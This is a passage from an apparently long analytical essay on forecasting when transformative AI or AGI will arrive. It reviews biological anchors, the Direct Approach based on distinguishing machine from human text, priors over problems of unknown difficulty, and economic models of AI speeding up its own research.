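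This evidence limits the *number* of lucky steps, but not how unlikely any one of them was. The origin of neurons alone could account for all 3,300 bits in the example. That might not matter to an engineer, because a computer model of a neuron can copy the result without repeating the search. But the forecast could be wrong if there was an unlikely step that nobody has recognised and that engineers would also have to find.

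### The dates

Cotra combined the genome and evolution anchors with four others. The lifetime anchor starts from the number of operations a brain performs while a person grows up. The other three scale up ordinary neural networks to roughly the size of a brain, with short, medium or long horizons. Cotra then estimated when someone could afford the required computing, with a median date of 2052.

Cotra's model limited how far algorithms could still improve. The table uses a simpler calculation. It starts with the roughly 10^23 operations used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and assumes that "effective" computing, which counts better algorithms as additional computing power, grows at a constant rate. The two rates come from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander. Cotra and, in a later model, Tom Davidson had expected growth of about 3.6 times a year, while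 data from Epoch AI suggest 10.7 times.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Cotra's weight | Date at 3.6 times a year | Date at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

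The remaining 10 per cent is for the possibility that even evolution's total isn't enough. The genome and evolution anchors differ by 25 doublings, but at the faster rate their dates are only seven years apart. Changing the rate moves the genome anchor's date by nine years and the evolution anchor's by fifteen.

Most of the error in the rate came from algorithms. Cotra expected them to improve by about 30 per cent a year, whereas the later estimate is 200 per cent. Her main source was a paper on image recognition, where the computing needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers couldn't work on that goal directly. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching the 2012 program. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had studied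 least.

Alexander reports that she had moved her median to 2040 by 2022, and that John Crox got 2030 by putting Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model. Nobody can check these dates yet because the machine they concern doesn't exist, but Alexander thinks the 2050s are no longer plausible.

Critics of the original forecast focused on different weaknesses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distrusted the anchors and expected a new method to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander replies that no such method had appeared by 2026, although Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model amounted mostly to an assumption about Moore's Law, and noted in passing that the figure for algorithms had little support, which Alexander thinks was the real problem. Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing,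 AI timelines* defends the method as a way to set rough limits on the date.

The genome anchor had little influence on the forecast. Alexander reports that using only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes it.

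## Can the difference between machine and human text be turned into a date?

The biological anchors start from guesses about brains and evolution, while a later method, which Barnett called the Direct Approach, starts from a measurement of how accurately a language model predicts text. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) ask how much text an expert would have to read to tell the model's writing from a person's. They argue that if the expert needs more text than a task involves, the model can do that task about as well as a person.

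Suppose a chess grandmaster needs to see 250 moves, on average, to tell a program from another grandmaster. Very few games last that long, so in any one game the program plays like a grandmaster. This argument assumes that a program is competent if it can't be told apart from a competent human. But a program can be competent without being indistinguishable from a human, since it can play Go very well and still be easy to recognise. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore present their result as an upper limit on the computing needed to train a competent model.

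### From prediction errors to a length of text

Before each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next in a human text. The natural logarithm gives the loss in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Even a perfect model would have some loss, since nobody's next word is fully predictable. That minimum is the entropy of human text, and the rest is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between human text and the model:

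loss = entropy of human text + Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The divergence also determines how quickly a judge can identify the author. Imagine an ideal judge who knows how likely a person and the model each are to write any given token. The judge reads one token at a time and starts with even odds. If the next word is "cat", and a person would write it there 2 per cent of the time and the model 1 per cent, the odds that a person is writing double. Each token multiplies the odds in this way, so the logarithms add up. If a person is in fact writing, the average token adds exactly the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A judge who wants odds of ten to one stops when the total reaches ln 10, or about 2.3, which takes roughly

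tokens = ln 10 ÷ (loss − entropy).

With a gap of 0.01 nats per token, the judge needs 230 tokens, and with a gap of 0.0001, 23,000.

*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) derives the rule in this form. Liu adds that the total moves up and down like a random walk with a drift, so the author may be identifiable early in one text and much later in another. Barnett notes in his plain-language account, *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, that no other way of judging the text can be faster on average.

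### From a length of text to computing power

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported training more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the formula

loss = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model that DeepMind built on the basis of this work. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The Direct Approach takes *E* as the entropy of human text, so the other two terms are the gap that the judge can exploit.

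Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations. If developers divide a budget of *C* operations optimally between model size and training text, the gap shrinks in proportion to *C*^−*a*, where *a* = αβ ÷ (α + β). Liu gives the gap as 1,070 ÷ *C*^0.154 nats per token. Because the exponent is small, a hundred times as much computation only doubles the length of text the judge needs.

For a model's text to pass as human at a hundred times the length, the gap between machine and human text must be a hundred times smaller. If *a* is 0.15, a round value used for illustration, shrinking the gap that much requires 100^(1/0.15), or about 2 × 10^13, times as much computing. If the computing available for training grows fivefold a year, reaching that amount takes about 19 years.

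Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* argues that each year of algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed for a given quality to about a third, but doesn't change how steeply that requirement rises with quality. With the same exponent of 0.15, a threefold saving lengthens the convincing text by only 18 per cent.

### Human judges

No real judge knows the exact probabilities, so Barnett and Besiroglu assume that people use a fixed fraction of the evidence in a text. A judge who uses a tenth of it has what they call a slowdown factor of 10 and needs ten times as much text as the ideal judge. A model that has to fool only human judges can therefore produce text that differs more from human text, so it needs less training.

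They proposed measuring this factor with an experiment in which volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90 per cent sure whether a person or a model wrote it. The experimenters would reward both speed and accuracy. Liu expects a difficulty because nobody can calculate how likely a person is to write a phrase that has never occurred in any collection of texts. He suggests having volunteers tell two language models apart instead, since both models' probabilities are available.

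Epoch AI, Barnett and Besiroglu's employer, used an internal poll to get a provisional figure for the slowdown. Its *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a median of 53, with a 70 per cent chance that the true figure lies between about 10 and 290.

Liu got a lower estimate of the slowdown from *Human or Not?*, a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a machine. They were right 60 to 70 per cent of the time after reading about 30 to 50 tokens, which implies that they gained 0.01 to 0.03 nats per token. The Chinchilla law gives a gap of 0.14 nats per token for a model trained with as much computing as GPT-4, so the slowdown would be between 5 and 14. The estimate is rough because the game also used other models, and players could ask questions, unlike the judge in the theory.

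A single slowdown factor may also be the wrong way to describe human judges, because it doesn't allow for misreading the evidence. Judges who only overlook evidence should still be right at least half the time on average, but Jones and Bergen's interrogators misread it, and mistook GPT-4.5, when prompted to adopt a persona, for the human far more often than not.

### The published dates

Epoch AI chose scientific papers as the test because it thought a machine able to write them as well as scientists do could transform the economy. Nobody knows for how long a text must stay convincing for this purpose, so Epoch AI used a range from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The median was about 21,000 tokens, or nearly four papers at the average length of about 5,600. Epoch AI then combined the computing requirement with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms.

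According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the first public version of the Direct Approach model, from May 2023, gave a median date of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70 per cent chance by 2050. The last version gives a median of 2029, with a 10 per cent chance by 2025, 57 per cent by 2030 and 90 per cent by 2084.

In between, Epoch AI made two large changes. In July 2023 it lowered the computing requirement, because the method yields an upper limit and a forecast needs a central estimate. It counted how many powers of ten the requirement was above 10^25 operations and kept five sevenths of them, so a requirement of 10^32 became 10^30. That fraction doesn't come from the theory. In October 2023 Epoch AI raised its estimates of how fast spending would grow and algorithms would improve.

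The rough calculation in the table shows how much the result depends on the inputs. It uses Epoch AI's median length, odds of ten to one and the original Chinchilla law, and starts from the 2 × 10^25 operations that Liu gives for GPT-4 in 2023. It compares the fivefold growth from the illustration with the 10.7-fold growth in effective computing that later Epoch AI data suggest.

| Assumptions | Operations needed | Date at 5 times a year | Date at 10.7 times a year |
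|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown of 53 | 10^34 | 2035 | 2031 |
| Slowdown of 53, with the July 2023 reduction | 3 × 10^31 | 2032 | 2029 |
| Slowdown of 10 | 5 × 10^38 | 2042 | 2036 |
| Slowdown of 290 | 2 × 10^29 | 2029 | 2027 |

The plausible slowdowns span a factor of 29. Because the exponent is small, the corresponding amounts of computing span a factor of nearly three billion. Computing grows fast enough to cover that range in 9 or 13 years.

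Liu used the same theory and got a date a century later. He calculated that, with a slowdown of 10, GPT-4 could write about 150 words before a judge reached odds of ten to one. A paper of 4,000 words is 27 times as long and would need about two billion times as much computing. If GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, this model would cost 2 × 10^16 dollars, or about 200 years of world output. Even if the world spent half its growing output on the project, it couldn't afford the model until 2133. Liu concluded that the first machine to match human scientists would not simply be a larger GPT.

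His date assumes that computing never gets cheaper and algorithms never improve. If effective computing for training grows fivefold a year, it will increase by a factor of two billion in about 13 years, which gives a date of 2036.

The method's developers didn't fully trust its dates either. Barnett thought the Direct Approach would most likely prove useless for forecasting, though he considered the existing alternatives worse. An early version put the probability that transformative AI already existed at about 12 per cent, which later versions corrected for. Epoch AI warns that the model's output is not its authors' overall view. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, also from Epoch AI, argues for a 47 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2043, which implies a much later median than the model's.

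Other forecasters put even less weight on the model's answer. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, estimated some of the quantities the model needs. With their estimates, the model gives a 53 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but they gave 3.75 per cent when asked directly. For the tournament's experts, the figures are 65 and 16 per cent. Both groups may have doubted that enough computing and convincing text would lead to transformative AI, or they may not have thought through what their own estimates implied.

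### The entropy of human text

The method needs a precise value for the entropy of human text, and nobody has one. In 1951 Shannon had people guess the next letter of a passage until they got it right, and estimated between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The later estimates Liu collected include 0.86 bits per character, from the best compression of a large sample of Wikipedia, and about 0.54, from DeepMind's value for *E* of 1.69 nats per token.

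Most of these figures are upper limits. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) gives the standard reason, that a model's loss on a text can't be lower on average than the true entropy. A better model may always reveal more regularity, just as someone may always find a shorter program for a string, because Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed. *E* is an extrapolation from the losses of finite models.

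That extrapolation has already changed once. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula. *E* rose from 1.69 to 1.82 nats (standard error 0.03). DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed.

A difference of 0.12 nats is small relative to the total loss, but the judge's task depends only on the loss that remains after subtracting *E*. Suppose a model's measured loss is 1.85 nats. An ideal judge needs 15 tokens to recognise the model's text with the old value of *E*, and 70 with the new one. If *E* is one standard error above the new value, the judge needs about 820.

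A forecaster can avoid the subtraction by using the other two terms of the formula, as in the table, but an error in *E* still affects the exponents. Changing *E* changes how steeply the rest of the curve has to fall to match the data. In the new fit, *a* is 0.178 instead of 0.155, and the table's first row falls from 10^34 operations to about 6 × 10^31. That brings the date forward from 2035 to 2032 at fivefold growth.

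In *Now this is forecasting* (2024), the research group Convergence Analysis put the corrected values into Epoch AI's code and also got earlier dates. The group found that plausible changes to the slowdown and the required length could delay the median by decades. Epoch AI's log of changes to the model ends in March 2024 and doesn't include a switch to the corrected law.

More careful fitting doesn't remove the problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training results and looked for all the curves that match each set at least as well as the one the standard procedure returns. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest amount of computing in the data, the computing needed to reach the same loss differed between the extreme curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. If computing grows fivefold a year, that is a difference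 of one and a half to three years. Part of the spread comes from imperfect fitting, but in an artificial example, two curves within 1 per cent of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold.

Those curves cover a 300-fold extrapolation. The 10^34 operations in the table are 500 million times as many as GPT-4 used, and GPT-4 was far larger than any model used to fit the Chinchilla law.

English text may not have a single entropy. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how well four language models predict the next character as they see more of the preceding text. On web pages, the average information per character was still falling slowly after about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, though for poetry it seemed to reach a minimum. They think the entropy per character might fall to zero as the preceding text grows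 without limit. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) suggests that the slow fall happens because a reader keeps learning about the hidden rules behind a particular text and so predicts it better.

Ten thousand characters is less than half an average paper. If connections between distant passages matter, a judge who reads the whole paper can use evidence that a model with a shorter context misses. The fitted *E* would then include errors that a better model could avoid, and the gap would be larger than the formula suggests. Barnett accepted that a model with limited context probably wouldn't reach the true entropy. Correcting this error would move the forecasts later, whereas correcting the Chinchilla law moved them earlier.

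The derivation also assumes that the statistics of language stay the same throughout. A commenter on Barnett's post objected that events outside the text influence what people write, and thought ignoring this biases the method towards early dates.

### Does convincing text require competence?

Barnett argues that any defect in a model's competence would help a judge recognise its output, so a model whose output no one can recognise has no defects that matter. This is plausible if the judge reads the model's own papers, but the calculation uses the loss, which measures how well the model predicts *human* papers. Liu assumes that measuring on either kind of paper gives nearly the same result once the model is close enough to a person.

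A model's text can be hard to tell from human text and still usually be wrong if the difficulty of the task lies in a few places. Suppose a paper of 5,600 tokens contains one decisive step, which human authors always get right, and a model predicts everything else perfectly but gives the right step a probability of only one in ten. Its extra loss on that step is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, which averages 0.0004 nats per token over the whole paper. By the rule, even an ideal judge needs 5,600 tokens to tell the difference, so the model counts as just able to write the paper, but nine out of ten of its papers would be wrong. If human judges need ten times as many tokens as an ideal judge (a slowdown of 10), the paper could contain ten such steps and the model would still count as able to write it, though it would get them all right only once in ten billion attempts.

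This is an extreme case, but research does depend on steps that take up little space. One commenter similarly argued that equations are often short even though finding them requires keeping many things in mind. The length of the finished text may therefore be a poor guide to how long the model has to reason without a mistake. Others objected that an important paper says something new, so matching the statistics of existing papers isn't enough, and that scientists have to run experiments as well as write. Barnett replied that he wanted to predict when models could reason reliably over long stretches, and agreed that this ability might not transform science by itself.

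The opposite error, overestimating the compute a model needs, is also possible. An ideal judge can use a writer's comma habits as evidence, so a model that has to escape detection must copy those habits as well as the reasoning. It must also make mistakes at the rate people do. Imitating habits and mistakes doesn't help with the science, and no employer would pay for it, but the estimate includes the compute needed to learn it.

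In mathematics, at least, imitating people has turned out to be harder than doing the work. Language models proved new theorems in 2026 without having to pass for human mathematicians, and without anyone having to spend 200 years of world output. Liu was right that such a machine wouldn't simply be a larger GPT, although producing a checked proof is a much narrower task than research in general.

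### Loss and ability since 2023

Forecasters have predicted loss itself quite well. In early 2021, users of the forecasting website Metaculus predicted that the best model two years later would have a perplexity (*e* to the power of the loss) of 15.5 on WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. The result was 14.8, so they were off by about 0.05 nats per word. That is very good for a forecast of progress, but the gap required in the table's first row is only about 0.006 nats per token.

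Test scores are also fairly predictable over limited increases in computing power. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* used computing power to predict average scores on two large collections of questions. For models trained with up to ten times as much computing power as those in the data, the average error was 6 percentage points, and it grew as that gap widened. The prediction worked only once scores had begun to rise, so it helps little in predicting abilities that no model shows yet.

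Forecasting ability may not require predicting loss first. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) predicted accuracy on several popular tests directly from the training budget. With a fixed ratio of text to parameters, a simple power law described the results and extrapolated better than predicting loss and then converting it into accuracy. This supports the idea that ability grows regularly with computing, but not the idea that loss is the best measure of ability.

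Reinforcement learning has weakened the connection further. After a model has learned to predict text, developers now have it attempt large numbers of problems and reward it for correct answers. The Chinchilla law has no term for this second stage, which can leave two models that had the same loss after the first stage with very different abilities. The second stage also doesn't reward models for writing more like people, so a model may become more capable while its text becomes easier to recognise as machine-written.

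Instructions can have a similar effect without any training, as telling GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona did in Jones and Bergen's experiment. A formula based on the training budget cannot predict such a change.

Transformative AI had not arrived by 2025, an outcome to which the forecast gave a 90 per cent probability. The forecast's median date, 2029, has not yet passed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which the institute gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees. Tests like this, and measurements of how long a task models can complete, show more directly than the loss whether a model can replace a researcher, and neither requires knowing the entropy of English.

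## What can be forecast when difficulty and pace are both unknown?

Forecasters of machine intelligence have no agreed test for success, whereas anyone can check the factors of an RSA number by multiplying them. Language models have passed the Turing test, but it mainly measures how humanlike a machine is. Cotra forecast the arrival of a machine that would transform the economy. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. A machine might have all those abilities and still be too expensive to meet his definition, so two forecasters who agree about the technology may give dates years apart if they define the milestone differently.

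Nobody has a solution for AI, so we can't measure its length or how much search it takes to find, and there may be many different solutions. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, point out that the Riemann hypothesis has a clear statement and lacks only a proof, whereas nobody knows which insights AI still needs. Forecasting would be somewhat easier if several insights could each lead to AI separately, but they say this assumption needs good grounds. If five approaches each have a 10 per cent chance of succeeding within a decade and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 per cent. That chance may be no more than 10 per cent if they all depend on the same missing idea.

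### Spreading belief over orders of magnitude

In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a way to reason about problems that need to be solved only once, such as designing an economical fusion reactor, and whose difficulty we don't know even to within a factor of ten. He assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty *D* and that people solve it once they have spent *D* units of effort. Roughly, he counts the difficulty as unknown if no tenfold range has more than a 30 per cent chance of containing *D*.

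With so little knowledge, he suggests spreading belief evenly over orders of magnitude, from the lowest plausible difficulty *x* to the highest, *y*. The chance of success by the time people have spent *z* units is then

ln(*z*/*x*) ÷ ln(*y*/*x*).

Under this formula, every doubling of the total effort is equally likely to bring success. If people have put in *z* units of effort and failed, the forecaster rules out difficulties below *z*, and the chance that doubling the effort will succeed becomes ln 2 ÷ ln(*y*/*z*).

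For example, suppose 1,000 units of effort have failed to solve a problem that requires fewer than a million in total. There are about ten doublings between 1,000 and a million, so doubling the effort has about a 10 per cent chance of success. The next single unit has about a 1 in 6,900 chance.

The ceiling is usually a guess, but the result is not very sensitive to it. The chance is 10 per cent with a ceiling of a million, 5 per cent with a ceiling of a billion, and 15 per cent with a ceiling of 100,000.

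But the ceiling oddly makes the next doubling more likely to succeed as people get close to it. After 100,000 units without success, the next doubling has a 30 per cent chance, and after 500,000 it is certain to succeed. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no ceiling. Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed it for the difficulty of general-purpose AI. The chance that the next unit succeeds is then α ÷ *z*, and every doubling has the same chance of success however many have failed. That chance is 50 per cent if α is 1, and about 10 per cent if α is 0.15. One could estimate α from solved problems, but leaving out the unsolved ones would make success look too easy, as it did for mathematical conjectures.

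Both distributions assume that the problem has a solution. Suppose we initially gave a one-in-five chance that a task was impossible, and spread the rest of our belief evenly on a logarithmic scale between one unit and a million. Failure after 1,000 units rules out half of that range. The chance that the task is impossible then rises to one in three, and the chance of success in the next doubling is 7 per cent, instead of the 10 per cent it would be if a solution were certain to exist.

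Cotton-Barratt offers the method as a starting point for people who know almost nothing about a problem. It gives the wrong answer if someone already has a slow solution that is certain to work at a known cost, because much of the probability belongs at that cost. It also gives every unit of effort a small chance of success, although nobody expects spending another $100 today to produce a fusion reactor.

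### Counting failed years

Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since learned only how much effort went into it and that nobody had built AGI. He asked how likely this person should think AGI is. He started from Laplace's rule of succession, which applies when we know nothing about the chance of success in each trial. After *n* failures, the rule gives the next trial a 1 in *n* + 2 chance of success. Treating each year as a trial, Davidson got a 20 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

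He rejected this figure because the rule gives the first trial a 50 per cent chance of success. A forecaster using the rule in 1956 would have given even odds of AGI within a year, and odds of ten to one in favour within ten years.

Davidson therefore made the chance of success in the first trial an adjustable input. If it is 1 in *X*, then with his preferred setting for how quickly failures should lower it, the chance of success in the next *m* years after *n* failed ones works out as

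*m* ÷ (*X* − 1 + *n* + *m*).

After 64 years of failure up to 2020, setting *X* to 2 gives a 20 per cent chance of success in the next 16 years, the same as Laplace's rule. Davidson judged from earlier technologies that *X* should be between 100 and 1,000. A value of 300 lowers the chance to 4 per cent.

He also tried defining a trial by effort instead of years, as a fixed percentage increase in either the total number of researcher-years or the computing used to develop the largest AI systems. He chose percentages because he was very uncertain about the order of magnitude of the effort required, which is also why Cotton-Barratt works with doublings. Both quantities were growing quickly, so there would be many trials by 2036. The table shows his probability of AGI by 2036 for low, central and high first-trial probabilities. The last column combines the high value with a start in 2000 instead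 of 1956.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| More researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| More computing | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson gave each of the three definitions an initial weight of 30 per cent and reserved 10 per cent for AGI being impossible. This produced his central estimate of an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. Other choices he found plausible gave between 1 and 18 per cent. He set the weights by intuition and expected other people to get different results.

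The failures since 1956 change the forecast little. With *X* at 300, the chance of AGI in the first sixteen years would have been 5 per cent, and after 64 years of failure the chance for the next sixteen is still 4 per cent. Anyone who gives much less than 5 per cent must have thought from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years, or must have other evidence.

The framework also leaves out partial success. Applying the calendar version again at the end of 2025 would lower the chance of AGI by the same deadline from 4 to 3 per cent, because five more years had passed without it, even though AI had improved greatly in that time. Davidson meant his figure as a prior that others would adjust using such evidence.

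### Counting missing insights

Another approach is to list the ideas that are still missing and estimate how often researchers find such ideas. Suppose that five are missing and that researchers find them one after another, taking an average of eight years for each. The expected wait is 40 years, but if researchers are equally likely to find the next idea at any moment, there is an 80 per cent chance that the total falls between 19 and 64 years. If they can look for all five at once, the expected wait falls to 18 years. The forecast is therefore very uncertain even if the count is right and the average rate is known.

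Davidson tried a version in which AGI requires several separate achievements. This lowered the estimated chance of success in the first few decades, when researchers were unlikely to have finished them all. The estimated chance of AGI by 2036 hardly changed, because he made no assumption about how many achievements were already complete by 2020. A forecaster can use a count of the required achievements only if they know how many remain, and Davidson had deliberately excluded that information.

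Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which takes hard work and money, from insight. People forecast grind fairly well unless they are working on the project themselves. Video games involve a lot of creative work, yet their predicted release dates are seldom absurd, though often too optimistic. Armstrong and Sotala would accept a forecast based on grind only if the forecaster can show that no new insight is needed, which many predictions based on faster computers don't do.

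Experts can misjudge which insights will be hard even when they know exactly what they are looking for. Luke Muehlhauser's 2013 essay for MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, recounts a lecture by the mathematician David Hilbert in the early 1920s. Hilbert thought that everyone in the room would probably live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and that some would see one of Fermat's last theorem. He expected none of them to see a proof that a particular number involving √2 was transcendental, meaning that it does not solve any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. That was proved only a few years later, while Fermat's last theorem took until the 1990s and the Riemann hypothesis is still open.

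### Does a recent breakthrough make another more likely?

Recent progress might help a forecaster who can't count the missing ideas. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) studies this for a learner that tries to describe a set of data in as few bits as possible. Here, a breakthrough is a sudden drop in the length of the shortest description found so far. The goal is for self-improving machines to identify in advance which tasks deserve more computing.

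The chance of another breakthrough provably falls exponentially with the length of stagnation, which is the distance, in bits of complexity, between the last breakthrough and the current limit of the search. Each further bit roughly halves the chance, so after ten more bits without progress, another breakthrough is about a thousand times less likely. The number and size of earlier breakthroughs hardly affect this chance, although many practical methods for choosing a machine's next task use the size of the latest improvement.

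The amount of progress to expect depends on where the data come from. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare data produced by typing random digits with data produced by typing random programs and running them. Suppose the shortest description found so far has 1,000 bits and the search has covered models of up to 200 bits. If another breakthrough exists, the final description should have about 998 bits for random digits and 600 for random programs. A breakthrough is also about 800 times as likely to exist for random programs, so the expected reduction in length is about 160,000 times as large. For a third source, which also favours programs that run quickly, the expected reduction is practically zero.

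This result cannot be converted into years. To make the theorem independent of any particular computer, Herrmann and Schmidhuber measure running time by the busy beaver function, the largest number of steps that a program of a given length can take before it halts. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so most of the running times in the theorem are physically impossible. The formula also contains an unspecified error that grows with the logarithm of the data's length. For long data, this error could exceed ten or twenty bits of stagnation.

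Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore tested the idea on very short programs in three simple computing systems. They ran every program up to a chosen length for at most 100,000 steps each. The largest test included about 2.3 billion programs. In all three systems, the average remaining progress shrank as the time since the last progress grew.

Science may not resemble a collection of random programs. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect the whole history of progress to matter in structured fields such as biology, where each discovery tends to expose new puzzles and a long series of discoveries is unlikely to stop abruptly. Recent breakthroughs in AI are thus some reason to expect more, and a long stagnation would be a reason to expect fewer. We can't use the theorem to work out how many breakthroughs are still needed or when they will come.

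### How a changing pace moves the date

Even someone who knew exactly how much work remained would still have to forecast the pace. If 1,000 units remain and 50 are completed each year, the work takes 20 years. If the pace grows by 20 per cent a year, it takes about nine. If the pace falls by 5 per cent a year because ideas become harder to find, the work is never finished, since the sum 50 + 47.5 + 45.1 and so on approaches 1,000 without reaching it.

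As under the writing rule, growth makes the forecast less sensitive to errors in the estimated amount of work. With 20 per cent growth, ten times as much work takes 20 years instead of nine.

The same arithmetic works with Cotton-Barratt's distribution. In the example where 1,000 units of effort had failed to solve the problem and the ceiling was a million, the chance of success within 20 years is 10 per cent at a constant 50 units a year. It is 34 per cent if that pace grows by 20 per cent a year, because total effort then increases tenfold instead of doubling.

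### When machines join the researchers

In AI, the pace could also grow because the machines themselves start doing research. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modelled this with two equations:

d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* × *c*

Here *c* is the size of the computer science community, including machines, and *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is annual spending on machines, scaled so that 1 would buy enough computing at the starting price to match the whole human community. *A* is about 0.173, which halves the price of computing every four years while the community stays the same size.

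In the first equation, cheaper computing speeds up the addition of machine researchers, and in the second, more researchers speed up the fall in computing costs. Together they make the community infinitely large within a finite time. Solomonoff put that time at 4.62 years for *R* = 1, 11.11 years for 0.1 and 21.51 years for 0.01, so spending a hundredth as much delays the result by only about 17 years. Integrating his equations gives about a tenth of a year less in each case.

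He estimated that hardware with the power of a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then makes *R* equal to 0.1, so his figures put the infinity in about 2036. He didn't expect anything to become infinite, and thought the equations would break down before then. But he thought the community could easily grow a hundredfold between 2025 and 2036.

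This date depends on people first building a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability. Solomonoff thought the main bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which he expected within 1 to 50 years, most likely 2 to 25. He allowed another five to ten years for machines that improve themselves and read English, and a few more for human-level ability in fields such as mathematics. He calculated the effect of machine researchers to a hundredth of a year, even though his estimate for the theory they depend on spanned about 50 years.

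### Is the feedback strong enough?

Solomonoff's equations assume that improvements never become harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, drop that assumption and derive a condition under which progress in AI keeps accelerating without any growth in human labour or training compute. Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing to train a model to the same level. The acceleration sustains itself if

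*s* + *r* × *q* > 1.

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. *s* is the effect of existing efficiency on the rate of further improvement, *r* is the effect of AI capabilities on that rate, and *q* is the effect of efficiency on capabilities.

In Solomonoff's equations, the term corresponding to *s* is exactly 1, because a community of fixed size improves computing by the same percentage every year. Any contribution from machines then causes acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues report that *s* is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. If it were 0.4 for AI, the machines' contribution, *r* × *q*, would have to exceed 0.6 to cause acceleration.

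They then used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score, to estimate roughly whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. It would if each extra point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9 per cent per point since the launch of coding agents, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Over ten points, 9 per cent multiplies productivity by 2.4, whereas 15 per cent would multiply it by 4. So AI already speeds up research, but not enough to keep progress accelerating by itself. The effect has been growing, however, and they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

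The estimate is a weak basis for forecasting a date. Two of the nine economists call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They are least certain about the model's link between better AI models and the rate of algorithmic progress, and the comparison of 9 with 15 per cent depends on that link. A shortage of data, computing power or human judgement could also weaken the feedback later.

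AI companies have published some evidence on this link. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from copying short pieces of code from chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. The company states that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

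These percentages don't directly give the speed of research. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would go 1.35 times as fast. At 80 per cent, it would go five times as fast, but writing code is only part of research. The work that people still do limits the gain, and Claude can lead a project without doing it instantly.

AI research might also speed up while AGI in Davidson's sense remains far away. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising AI systems, from the broad ones that most economic work requires. Machines could become much better at the narrow abilities without getting much better at the broad ones.

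### Extending a trend instead

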